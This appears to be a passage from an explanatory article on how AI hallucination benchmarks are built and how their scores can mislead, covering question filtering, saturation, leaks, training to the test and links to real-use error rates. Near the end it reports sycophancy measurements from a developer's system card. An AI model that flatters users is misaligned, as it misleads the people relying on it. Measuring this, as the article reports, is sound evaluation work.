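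The tests also define "hallucination" differently. OpenAI's rate counts falsehoods. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim supported neither by what the model learned in training nor by the documents in front of it. Nobody can look up what a model learned, so HalluHard uses the model's citations as evidence. It therefore counts a fact that the model learned but attributed to the wrong paper as a hallucination, even though the definition excludes it. Its score is a better measure of whether a reader could trace a claim than of whether the model invented it.

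The published results don't show how much of the gap each difference explains. A tester could find out by requiring citations in answers to the LongFact questions and by grading the HalluHard answers only on whether they are true. Until then, "GPT-5 is wrong 1% of the time" and "GPT-5 hallucinates 72% of the time" are both misleading without the name of the test.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

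Benchmark builders look for questions that models get wrong. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues favoured the less common topics among users' questions. They tested the questions on five strong open-weight models and kept only the questions that all five got wrong.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the five models all miss 100 of them. A better model answers 880 of the other 900 correctly, and 55 of the hard 100. Its error rate is 6.5% across all 1,000 questions but 45% on the benchmark, which contains only the hard ones. These numbers are invented, but the real filter also raises the measured error rate. GPT-5's score of about 56% on this test doesn't mean that it gets nearly half of users' factual questions wrong.

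Removing easy questions later has a similar effect. Most models' scores fell when Artificial Analysis did this in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, so scores from the two versions can't be compared to track progress.

Filtering can also change the ranking if the model used as a filter is also being tested. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in the Parametric test by filtering with models that weren't on the leaderboard. For FACTS Search, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and two of the test's four parts also leave out questions that a Gemini model could answer with search.

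Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 15 models on Grounding but thirteenth on Search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second on Grounding but last on Search. These two models make the tests look unrelated. The correlation between Search and Grounding is only 0.04 across all 15 models, but 0.54 without them. The builders had selected the Search questions partly by one of the two models' failures. That may not fully explain the low Search ranks, since Gemini 3 Pro came first on Search.

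### Saturation, leaks and training to the test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that the differences between them mean little. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so a better model could gain only about two points. LongFact is also nearly saturated. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives GPT-5 with reasoning an error rate of 0.7% to 1.0% on LongFact and the biographies, so the grader's mistakes could easily outnumber the model's.

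Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or something very close to them. In a test of recall, the training data is supposed to contain the facts, so contamination matters only if the model has learned the test's own answers. In a grounding test, if the document is a well-known report that was in the training data, the model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the supplied text, and the judge will still find every claim in the document.

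Artificial Analysis looked for leaks by comparing scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, because public scores would have been higher if many models had memorised the public answers. There could still be an exception, since one model with a 17-point advantage on the public questions would shift the average by only 0.2 points, though that model would stand out on a chart. Readers can't make the same comparison for FACTS because its table averages public and private results.

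A private set gives no protection against training to the test. If a developer practises on thousands of questions in the same style, scores will rise on both the public and private sets. Bean and colleagues argue that this happens even when everyone acts in good faith, because researchers keep the methods that raise the score. Developers have a growing incentive to raise their scores on AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it now makes up 15% of the company's main index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This encourages developers to reduce confident errors, as Kalai and colleagues wanted, but also to tune their models to this kind of question.

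### Languages, fields and facts that change

Artificial Analysis describes its main index as primarily English and tests 16 languages separately with multiple-choice questions. Because these questions only require picking the right option, a high score in Swahili or Burmese is no evidence that a model can cite a source in that language or will abstain when it lacks the answer. Results can also differ greatly between languages. On the Formula 1 test, Grok 4.3 had much lower coverage in Portuguese than in English.

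Results vary between subjects too. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning had an error rate of 46.9% on legal questions and 87.3% on research questions. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three companies led the six fields in the first version of AA-Omniscience. They recommend choosing a model for the field where it will be used, and warn that their groupings of models as more or less reliable may not hold for other questions.

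Many fact tests also exclude questions whose answers are likely to change. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric require stable facts, and human raters for FACTS Search rejected questions whose answers might change within five years. This keeps the answer key correct, but it excludes questions like the tenant's. A question about a deadline that parliament can cut from 60 days to 30 would be unsuitable for these benchmarks, even if people ask it often.

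### What hard, narrow tests are good for

The builders of these tests have a good reason to use hard questions, which make differences between models easier to detect. Distinguishing a model with a 1% error rate from one with a 2% rate takes roughly 2,300 claims from each, assuming independent errors and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If harder questions raise the same models' error rates to 30% and 60%, about 40 claims from each are enough. A test of ordinary questions would cost far more to run and might still miss a real improvement.

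Hard tests can also track progress, even when their error rates don't describe normal use. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5 had an error rate of 71.8% on HalluHard and its successor GPT-5.2 had 58.8%. The questions and grading were the same for both, so the drop is evidence of improvement on this task. The two halves of AA-Omniscience also agree almost perfectly, so its ranking doesn't depend on which of its questions a model gets.

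A narrow test can reveal weaknesses that general ability scores don't show. In 2025, the older model Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which both had higher general ability. A company that chose by general ability alone could have picked a model that guessed more often.

This defence works for comparisons on questions similar to the benchmark's. Anyone who uses the ranking to choose a chatbot for everyday questions must also assume that the model that does better on the hard questions does better on everyday ones.

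### Whether scores predict errors in use

There is little evidence for or against that assumption. The most useful comes from OpenAI, which tested four models on prompts chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations. Its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of claims that a judge model with web access found incorrect. The table compares those figures with the same models' benchmark results. The LongFact columns cover LongFact's questions about people, places and other objects. OpenAI's chart of results with search on includes only two of the four models.

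| Model | SimpleQA, no search | LongFact, no search | LongFact, with search | ChatGPT-style prompts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 40% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 46% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 47% | 1.3% | | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 1.1% | | 12.9% |

With search on, LongFact correctly ranked GPT-5 ahead of o3, but it understated both models' error rates and overstated the improvement. GPT-5's error rate was about a sixth of o3's on LongFact and about a third on the ChatGPT-style prompts. OpenAI put particular effort into open-ended factual questions when it trained GPT-5, which might explain the larger gain on LongFact. Errors about well-documented subjects may also be easier to fix.

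On LongFact without search, GPT-4o appeared to be the best of the four models and o3 by far the worst, but the two were almost level on the ChatGPT-style prompts. Because only the ChatGPT-style test used search, this mismatch isn't clear evidence that LongFact predicts poorly. Error rates on SimpleQA were far higher than on the ChatGPT-style prompts, but the ranking was closer, with only o3 and GPT-5 without reasoning swapped, though a random ordering of four models would do at least that well one time in six.

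The ChatGPT-style test also has weaknesses. Human reviewers agreed with 75% of the judge's verdicts, and the remaining 25% is large next to an error rate of 4.5%. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. OpenAI was also testing its own products. Because the test measures whether claims are true, it can't show whether any benchmark predicts how often users receive claims they could trace to a source.

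The same system card contains a better example of prediction, for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages resembling ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 without reasoning scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This is one preliminary comparison by the developer, but the fixed test predicted the size of the change quite well, perhaps because its messages closely resembled real ones.

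Researchers could test whether models that do well on HalluHard or FACTS Grounding also give their users better evidence. For each of a dozen models, they would take a random sample of real conversations, with the users' consent, open the sources, and record how many of the model's claims the sources support.
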